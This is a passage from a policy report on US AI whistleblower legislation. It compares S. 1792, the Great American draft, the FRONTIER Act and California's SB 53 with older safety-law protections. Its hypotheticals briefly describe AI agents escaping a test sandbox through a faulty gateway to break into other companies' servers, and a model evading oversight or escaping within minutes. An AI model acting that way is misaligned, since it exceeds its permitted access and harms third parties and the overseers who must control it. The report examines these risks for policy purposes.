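The bill has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it applies to any business that pays the worker. It excludes common products with AI inside them, such as word processors, but it could protect a hospital technician who reports that an AI system is missing tumours on scans. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a long line of sector-specific laws. Unlike those laws, it covers a technology in every industry that uses it, which avoids the kind of gap that left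 aircraft manufacturers outside the aviation law until 2020.

### Contractors, regulators and Congress

The May 2025 text of S. 1792 already covers current and former independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues write that the defence-bill version improves on it by extending protection to them.

Employees of outside testing firms have a weaker position. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could leave out evaluators contracted to test frontier models. One likely reason is that it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. Suppose a developer hires a testing firm, dislikes what one of the firm's evaluators tells the government, and asks the firm to take her off the project. The bill bars the firm from punishing her because it is her employer, but the developer could argue that the bill does not bind it because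 it pays the firm, not her. In the Florida nuclear case, which involved a similar arrangement, the regulator could punish both companies.

A worker could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or a member or committee of Congress. The worker could also tell a supervisor or anyone else at the company with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include the press or outside experts.

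The reference to a "regulatory" agency creates a problem for AI workers that railway workers do not have, because AI has no federal regulator of its own. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models, but it works mainly through voluntary agreements and guidance, so a company could argue that the center is not a regulatory agency. Until Congress specifies who should receive reports, a cautious worker would be safer reporting to the Attorney General or a member of Congress.

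The bill lacks some protections found in the older laws. Unlike the aviation law, it does not mention workers who are about to make a report. It also has no clause on refusing dangerous work.

### Borrowed procedures and a short deadline

Most of the bill's machinery comes from older statutes.

| Part of S. 1792 | Older law with the same feature |
|---|---|
| "Substantial and specific danger" | Federal employee law, 1978 |
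| Complaint to the Labor Department and burdens of proof | AIR21, 2000 |
| Reports to colleagues who can investigate | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 |
| Kick-out to federal court after 180 days | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 |
| Double back pay, and time limits of three, six and ten years for lawsuits | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 |
| Jury trial and ban on forced arbitration | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as amended in 2010 |

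The National Law Review cites a more recent model, the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which protects people who report tax violations and gives them access to federal court and a jury.

A worker who wins under S. 1792 would get the job back with full seniority, twice the lost wages with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. The bill does not mention punitive damages. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not require arbitration or mediation first. The arbitration rule would help AI engineers in California, because SB 53 permits arbitration agreements.

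S. 1792 takes its time limit for lawsuits from Dodd-Frank and its complaint procedure from AIR21, and the two do not fit together perfectly. Dodd-Frank lets a worker go straight to court, so a time limit measured in years is useful. Under S. 1792, a worker must first complain to the Labor Department and wait 180 days before suing. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that first complaint, and the AIR21 procedure allows only 90 days. *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, by the National Whistleblower Center, which is campaigning for the bill, describes the limit for filing a claim as at least three years. A researcher who relied on that and first complained after four months would probably be too late.

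Congress could fix this by writing a 180-day deadline into the bill, as it did for railway and nuclear workers. It could also state that courts can enforce preliminary reinstatement orders. Otherwise, because S. 1792 adopts AIR21's procedure, it would leave open the same dispute that the two Exxon analysts' case did not resolve.

### Did the defence bill keep the amendment?

Sayidali and colleagues thought amendment 6115 gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as must-pass. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators had agreed on December 8, 2026. Its announcement does not mention AI whistleblowers, so whether the amendment survived is unclear from the announcement alone.

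According to the announcement, the text came from the bill the committee reported on June 16 and the one the House passed on July 22. The announcement mentions no version passed by the full Senate, which suggests that senators never voted on the amendment. In that case, the amendment could be in the final text only if negotiators added it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains acts on water projects and forests, so negotiators were willing to include unrelated subjects. If S. 1792 itself does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

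### The Great American draft and a puzzling cross-reference

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a discussion draft dated June 2, whose named sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Section 113 copies S. 1792's recipients of reports, procedure, remedies and ban on waivers almost word for word, and it also covers contractors. But it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law, and it drops S. 1792's clause on security vulnerabilities.

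Reports of dangers might still be protected, because the section also covers "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees. One of those paragraphs covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. An engineer could argue that Congress meant to give private workers the same protection, since the phrase would otherwise have very little effect and courts try to avoid readings that leave words without a purpose.

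A company could answer that those paragraphs protect only federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so a private engineer cannot make a disclosure under them. It could also argue that the engineer's reading is too broad, because the phrase is not limited to AI and the draft applies to almost any business. On that reading, a bakery worker who reported a dangerous oven would gain a federal claim under an AI law. A court might hesitate to read such a large change into a cross-reference. Copying S. 1792's clause on dangers would protect workers much more reliably.

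The draft does expand the list of violations that workers could report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Smaller frontier developers, down to $50 million in revenue, would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and could not knowingly mislead the public about catastrophic risk in their reports on new models. An employee who reasonably believed that the company had broken one of these rules could report it under section 113. The framework's value to a whistleblower would depend mostly on how specific its promises were.

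### What happens to the state laws?

S. 1792 would leave state protections in place, but the House proposals would override some of them.

The Great American draft would stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It exempts laws of general application, so New York's section 740, California's section 1102.5 and Illinois's general Whistleblower Act would survive. SB 53's whistleblower rules are at greater risk because they apply only to AI developers. California could argue that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, not model development. That argument is reasonable because the draft defines development as activities such as training a model and deciding whether it is safe to release. A developer would reply that a ban on punishing people who work on those decisions also regulates development.

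If the developer won, some California workers could have less protection than they do now. A safety evaluator who feared a catastrophe could no longer rely on SB 53's danger clause, and section 113 might protect her only if the company had broken federal law. Section 113 would add double back pay and a ban on forced arbitration, but these would help her only if it covered her report.

Obernolte's later bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require safety frameworks, outside audits and incident reports, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It does not protect workers who might supply evidence of safety problems. Members of the public could report critical safety incidents confidentially to a new Commerce Department official, who would have to review reports from developers but could ignore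 those from the public. An employee could presumably use this channel, but would have no claim under the act if the company worked out who had sent the report.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Retaliation is not on the list, so SB 53's protections for workers would probably survive. The bill could override requirements in California, New York and Illinois that developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, though a state could argue that requirements it had already enacted were not "new".

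Losing those duties would leave workers with fewer violations to report. The act would partly make up for this by creating similar federal duties, because the general laws in California and New York also protect reports of federal violations. But an engineer who knew that the company had broken a federal rule would have no clear protection for reporting it in a state without such a law.

S. 1792's definition of an AI violation covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so Gitau and colleagues list reports of state AI law violations as another gap. If Congress passed S. 1792 alone, an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on state law for protection unless the breach also involved a federal violation, a security vulnerability or an ignored danger.

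### Silence, unpaid testers and equity

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal whistleblower proposals but identify three gaps. They would like Congress to punish companies for imposing agreements that silence workers, protect testers whom the companies don't pay, and say explicitly that taking away equity is retaliation.

S. 1792 would prevent a company from using an agreement to override a whistleblower's rights, but it would not penalise the company for writing such an agreement. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, which found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable. They propose an AI version of the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. An AI version of the rule is probably the most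 valuable of their proposals, because it would help people who never file a complaint. But the SEC has investigators and authority over the companies it fines, and Congress would have to give an agency the same enforcement role for AI.

A company can close the accounts of unpaid academics and volunteers who probe its models for dangerous behaviour, or sue them for breaking its terms of service. None of the bills covers people who receive no pay. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to cut someone off. A retaliation law would need different remedies for these testers, because they have no wages to recover and no job to return to. A right to have access restored would be more useful to them.

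Equity can be worth more to an AI worker than salary, and employees of private companies often depend on their employer to arrange a sale. S. 1792 bans discrimination "in any other manner" and covers the terms of "post-employment", so a court could well treat the cancellation of vested shares as retaliation. The remedy is less certain, because the bill doubles back pay but does not mention shares, whose value a court might consider speculative. Daniel Kokotajlo had already resigned when he refused OpenAI's terms, so he might have had no lost wages to double.

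### Objections to a federal law

Trade secrets are the most obvious concern for companies. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* acknowledges that Congress must balance protecting them against allowing useful disclosures, but argues that S. 1792 is better than California's law and protects employers' legitimate interests. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the example of the misreported cyberattack test, doesn't consider the bill a giveaway to industry. In Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, he says that at worst it "doesn't go far enough".

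Workers may have as much reason to worry about trade secrets as companies do. The 2016 federal immunity from trade secret liability covers confidential disclosures to the government about a suspected violation of law. S. 1792 defines an "AI violation" to include ignoring a danger, but it does not make ignoring one illegal. A company could therefore sue an engineer who gave officials confidential test logs about a danger that broke no law. She could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, but S. 1792 protects only "lawful" acts, and the company would say that taking the logs was unlawful. Congress could prevent this dispute by extending the immunity to every report that S. 1792 protects.

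Employers could also object that the bill is too broad. It covers almost any business that uses AI, and it does not define an "appropriate" response to a danger, so an employee who lost an argument about safety could claim the company had responded inappropriately. The danger threshold and the same-action defence would defeat many weak claims, but companies would still have to contest them, and the Labor Department would receive them while it was proposing to reorganise its whistleblower work.

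### An engineer who warns before anything goes wrong

Suppose an engineer runs the test environments at a large frontier developer in California. She finds that a model in a hacking test could get through a faulty gateway and reach the open internet, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. She expects the model to break into other companies' servers and cause about $50 million in damage, but not to hurt anyone. Her manager refuses to postpone the test, which is a week away. No law or company policy requires a more secure gateway. She warns the FBI, and the company fires her the next day.

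Her job probably makes her a covered employee under SB 53, and she may report to a federal authority. But her report would not qualify, because $50 million is below the law's $1 billion threshold for property damage. She would have a good claim under S. 1792 because she identified a specific flaw, an imminent test and a likely kind of harm, and her manager had declined to act. If the gateway could also let someone steal the model's weights, she could report it as a security vulnerability.

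Under the Great American draft, her protection would depend on its cross-reference to the law for federal employees. She might find a violation once the draft's duties took effect, because a large developer's framework would have to cover the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use, and she could compare the framework's commitments with the gateway.

A clause modelled on the railway law would protect workers at AI developers for "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition". They would not need to estimate the damage, identify a broken rule or wait for a manager to refuse to act.

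| Law or proposal | Telling her manager about the flaw | Telling the FBI after he refuses to act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not protected, because the expected damage is too small | Not protected, for the same reason |
| S. 1792 | Uncertain, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond | Probably protected |
| Great American draft | Uncertain, because she knows of no violation | Uncertain, for the same reason |
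| FRONTIER Act | No protection from retaliation | No protection from retaliation |
| Railway-style hazard clause | Protected | Protected |

The hazard clause would also protect her if she was sincere but wrong about the gateway, provided courts read it as they did in *Ziparo* and *Monohon*.

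## Which other safety-law designs could work for AI, and where does the comparison fail?

A hazard clause would protect the engineer's warning, but it would not stop the test, support her during a long case or get an expert to examine her evidence. Older safety laws have tools for these problems that the federal AI bills mostly leave out. There is little research on which of these tools would suit AI companies. Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which is more theoretical than their case studies.

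### Refusing to run a dangerous test

Suppose the engineer's manager orders her to start the test herself. The right to refuse dangerous work that the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool* would not help her, because it covers danger to the worker and the test does not endanger her. The trucking law is a better model because it also lets drivers refuse to drive when they fear for the public. But they must fear serious injury, so Congress would have to extend the rule to serious damage for it to cover an attack on other companies' servers.

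Even then, the manager could ask a colleague to start the test. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that *Whirlpool* gives individuals a right to refuse, but not to halt a whole project. She proposes a stronger rule for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Any member of the technical staff could have a designated colleague halt a training run. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and ultimately from a board. Toyota's factories have a similar rule, which lets anyone on the line pull a cord to stop production.

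Someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff could instead request a pause, which other teams would review quickly. But even a quick review might take too long if a model could escape within minutes. A short automatic halt seems better for a private company too, because pausing a run is technically simple and a false alarm would do little harm. This is an inference from her proposal, which she did not write for private companies.

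Others have proposed different rights. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) propose protecting workers who refuse to break the law. That would not help the engineer, since no law requires a more secure gateway. Google DeepMind staff in Britain, who are campaigning against military contracts, want a much broader right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds (Fortune, 2026). Google rejected their request for union recognition but offered talks (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). Older safety laws offer little precedent for a right to refuse on moral grounds, because they tie refusals to danger or illegality.

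### Pay while the case runs

A well-paid engineer can probably last longer without wages than a miner. But dismissal also stops her shares from vesting and may threaten her right to stay in the country, so she also has reason to want temporary reinstatement. Ganz and Koch propose that courts grant temporary orders if there is reasonable cause to believe the employer broke the law, and that these orders remain in force during an appeal. SB 53 already does much the same for covered employees in California. The mining law goes further by requiring reinstatement unless the complaint is frivolous.

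An AI company would object to restoring system access to an engineer it suspects of leaking secrets. As in mining, it could instead pay her to stay at home, and let her shares keep vesting. Nobody appears to have tried this in AI, and it would require an agency that can assess a complaint within weeks. OSHA is currently too slow to do that.

### Fines that a large company would notice

California's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, which is 0.0002 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion. Ganz and Koch would set fines as a share of revenue and ideally pay them to the worker. At 0.1 percent, a rate chosen here for illustration, the same company would owe $5 million. Ganz and Koch also want criminal penalties for managers who retaliate, because a large company can treat even a substantial payout as a business cost.

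A regulator with its own power to punish retaliation could act when a worker was too frightened to sue. It could also pursue a developer that got a testing firm to drop an evaluator, a case S. 1792 might not cover. But it would need investigators who understood both employment disputes and AI research. Even with decades of experience, the NRC lost its largest case against the Tennessee Valley Authority. The NRC can also ban a manager from nuclear work because that work requires a licence. Congress would have to create an equivalent power for AI development, which requires no licence.

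### Learning from near misses

Suppose an engineer leaves a test machine connected to the open internet for an hour, and the model happens not to use the connection. She has good reason to keep quiet, but if she does, other companies may repeat the mistake. Confidential reporting could help. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a voluntary federal hub modelled partly on NASA's system for pilots. Contributors could share their identity with the hub's staff and no one else, and the forms would require as little information as possible. ARI argues that existing AI incident databases lack legal guarantees of confidentiality, so they mostly collect cases the media have already covered.

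In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also support incident reporting. They expect it to cost companies relatively little, since a company has to file only when something goes wrong. But they warn that defining which events count is hard, and that an agency needs enough staff to investigate them. Their proposal mainly concerns harm after a model's release, so it might miss the engineer's mistake.

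Confidential reporting works best when the body that collects reports cannot punish anyone. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that if the same organisations play several roles, companies may suppress reports or regulators may politicise them. It cites Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to separate incident reports under the EU's AI Act from liability and have independent bodies investigate them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could perhaps collect reports, as NASA does in aviation, because it has technical expertise and little power to punish. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary could suspend dangerous models under the FRONTIER Act, so reporting would be less separate from punishment than it is in aviation.

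The benefit of reporting is also unclear for an AI engineer. The FAA can waive a pilot's penalty, but an AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear her employer. The railway close-call agreements would suit her better because they bind the employer, but they depend on unions and on companies choosing to join.

Anonymity would also be harder to protect in AI. A pilot who reports to NASA is one among thousands, but a report that describes an unusual training method could identify the company and perhaps the team. Removing those details would protect the engineer but leave other companies with less to learn from. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by a pilot who once reported his own mistake to NASA, argues that AI incident reporting will succeed only if confidential reports produce public lessons.

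### Paying for information

Beri and Baker recommend an AI whistleblower office that would pay people a share of any penalty their information produced. They start from the SEC's range of 10 to 30 percent and suggest paying more, because AI workers may be giving up lucrative careers. The reward must stay below the penalty, or a company and an employee could break the law together, collect the reward and split the profit.

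Rewards may attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm to compliance as long as few succeed. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to only 47 people. Rewards might also weaken moral motives for reporting, but experiments on this have had conflicting results.

Low penalties are a bigger obstacle. Even if California paid a whistleblower 30 percent of its maximum $1 million penalty for breaking the main reporting duties, the reward would be $300,000. Ganz and Koch put the median total pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported data, so the reward would equal less than seven months' pay. Because the reward would be a share of a penalty, a worker who warned about a danger that broke no law would get nothing.

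For now, rewards probably suit export controls on AI chips better than most AI safety problems, because smuggling chips is clearly illegal. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower programme could help the Commerce Department find smuggling. They caution that very generous rewards might lead companies to resist audits, and recommend expanding the programme gradually.

A reward scheme can also encourage companies to deal with internal reports. Under the Justice Department's 2024 pilot programme, a company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint can qualify for a presumption against prosecution. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), this applies even if the whistleblower has already gone to the department.

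### Who should receive the reports?

Most of these ideas need an office that can understand a technical warning. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommends a government office or hotline and notes that the railway and trucking laws already provide for reporting channels. Trained staff could handle trade secrets safely, and workers would know where to go. Ganz and Koch add that the office should have access to AI experts and meet deadlines for replying, because people often stay silent if they expect nothing to happen. They also stress that an agency must have the power to act on the reports.

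LawAI suggests that, if companies worry about trade secrets, the law could protect only reports made to this office. An engineer who told only her manager would then have no protection, which is how Paul Somers lost his Dodd-Frank claim. A narrower rule seems better. The law could require workers to send sensitive documents only to the office, but still protect warnings they give to colleagues who can fix the problem.

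Beri and Baker also propose that the office advise people on whether they have reasonable cause to report a violation. This could help someone who cannot afford a lawyer or is too distressed to judge the evidence alone. But if the adviser said no and the worker reported anyway, the employer might use that advice against her. Congress could prevent this by making the advice confidential.

Companies need independent reviewers too. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises OpenAI for running its whistleblower channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the NRC's process for disagreements among its own staff. A three-person panel reviews each case, ideally with technical experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal. She would also let employees remain anonymous by having a representative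 speak for them.

### When experts disagree about the danger

A track inspector can measure a worn rail against a published limit, but AI researchers often disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that this disagreement could make a "substantial and specific danger" hard to prove. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that newer risks, such as AI persuasion, might not clearly count as dangers to public health.

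Existing law requires workers only to have a reasonable belief in the danger, or in some railway cases an honest one, not to prove it. A developer's own safety framework can also supply a standard. If the framework commits the developer to stop training when a model reaches a certain test score, an employee can point to that score. Bommasani and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea of good-faith reporting from cybersecurity, so that protection could cover reports of risky conduct that breaks company policy but no law.

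Judges would still have to decide which beliefs are reasonable when experts disagree. Bullock and Arnold think S. 1792 would probably not protect warnings about highly speculative harms, yet some of the most serious concerns about AI are highly speculative. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. That would cover uncertain dangers, but it seems too broad, because almost any leak about safety might slightly reduce that probability.

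Protecting the worker also does not determine how the regulator should respond to the report. A railway inspector who confirms a report can order a repair to a known standard, but an official overseeing AI might agree that a test result was worrying and still have no rule for when the company must stop.

### Evidence that is dangerous to share

Evidence of an AI hazard may include the model's weights, secret training methods or instructions for an attack. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could steal a rival's weights by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

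Workers in nuclear power and aviation can report safety problems even though secrecy matters there too. S. 1792 limits the risk of leaks by not protecting disclosures to the press. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues argue in *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (2025) that lawmakers can design protections that avoid trade-secret violations. In many cases, the worker would not need to take sensitive material. For example, an engineer does not need to copy a model's weights to report that former employees can still access them.

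Workers could also deliver their evidence in person. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that employees visit a building secured by the body that checks compliance. If every employee went, a visit would not reveal who had reported something. The paper notes that this would be especially impractical for companies such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, but it might work for a small safety team.

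A verbal description may not persuade officials, though, and they may have no power to demand the test logs. If the danger breaks no law, the worker has to choose between making a weak report and taking documents that the 2016 trade-secret immunity may not cover. An office that collected details of several companies' security flaws would also attract spies.

### What back pay misses

Ganz and Koch report, again from self-reported data, that equity makes up 44 to 57 percent of engineers' pay at Anthropic. Suppose an engineer earns $557,000 a year, half of it in shares, and wins her case 18 months after the company fires her. She has no other earnings, and the court doubles her lost salary but awards nothing for the shares.

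| Share price by the end of the case | Salary and shares lost | Award | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | $626,625 | $835,500 | $208,875 more than she lost |
| Does not change | $835,500 | $835,500 | Exactly what she lost |
| Doubles | $1,253,250 | $835,500 | $417,750 less than she lost |

Double back pay can therefore make up for the missing shares, but only if the share price does not rise. It would help a worker much less if she quickly found another job at the same salary, because she would have little back pay to double but would still have lost her shares.

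Ganz and Koch think that under existing case law a worker could probably recover lost equity, and perhaps have it doubled as part of back pay, but they want this written into statute. The railway law restores a worker's seniority, and a court could by analogy restore an engineer's place on her vesting schedule. Private shares would still be hard to value and sell.

Money also cannot easily repair a reputation in a small industry. Beri and Baker describe AI as relatively tight-knit, so a whistleblower may lose friends as well as a job. If she no longer wants to work for her old employer, she has few alternatives, because only a few other companies train comparable models. The nuclear law's protection for job applicants is a useful precedent, but an applicant would struggle to prove that a company rejected her because of a rumour about her report.

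### Visas tied to the employer

Many AI workers in the United States are foreign nationals whose right to stay depends on their job. Someone on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. That period would end long before the worker could go to court under S. 1792, so an employee could feel threatened even if a manager never mentioned the visa.

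One possible solution in existing law is the S visa, which is for people who supply information about criminal or terrorist organisations. Beri and Baker suggest granting S visas to international AI whistleblowers, including people outside the United States who know about export-control violations. But the government can grant only 250 a year, and the visas are not meant for people who warn about dangers that break no law.

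Ganz and Koch instead propose temporary permission to stay if there is reasonable cause to believe the reported conduct took place. This could exclude a worker whose warning was reasonable but wrong. A better test would be whether there was reasonable cause to believe the employer had retaliated, since the law is meant to prevent retaliation. The worker might also need permission to take another job while the case continued.

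Temporary reinstatement could help more, because it would preserve the job her visa depends on. But if the company paid her to stay at home, she would keep the visa only if immigration officials accepted that she was still employed. California and New York could not settle that question, because immigration status is a federal matter.

### Too many reports, or too little access?

Stronger protection could bring in more reports than an office can handle. A critic cited by Beri and Baker says the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift its tips. If it had 40, the 2024 total would be about 625 tips per person. An AI office would serve a much smaller workforce, but it could receive thousands of reports if it accepted them from anyone who used a chatbot.

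NASA's aviation reporting system shows that enough staff can handle a large number of reports. But NASA can learn from a report without deciding whether anyone broke the law, while a whistleblower office may have to investigate the company. Requiring specific facts would help screen out weak reports, though it might also screen out an early warning from someone who had seen only part of the evidence.

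Companies might also respond by letting fewer employees see dangerous test results. Transformer reports that executives fear whistleblowing could make their companies unmanageable or let staff release trade secrets. It is plausible, but not established, that some would restrict access for this reason. Retaliation law would do little to stop them, because a company can limit access without punishing anyone and often has good security reasons to do so.

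A duty to share test results inside the company would be a better safeguard. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams in a government project report at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. The reports would go to the project's leaders, internal auditors and a separate risk team. If Congress imposed a similar duty on private developers, more people would see a bad result, but one of them might still have to risk their job to report it outside the company.
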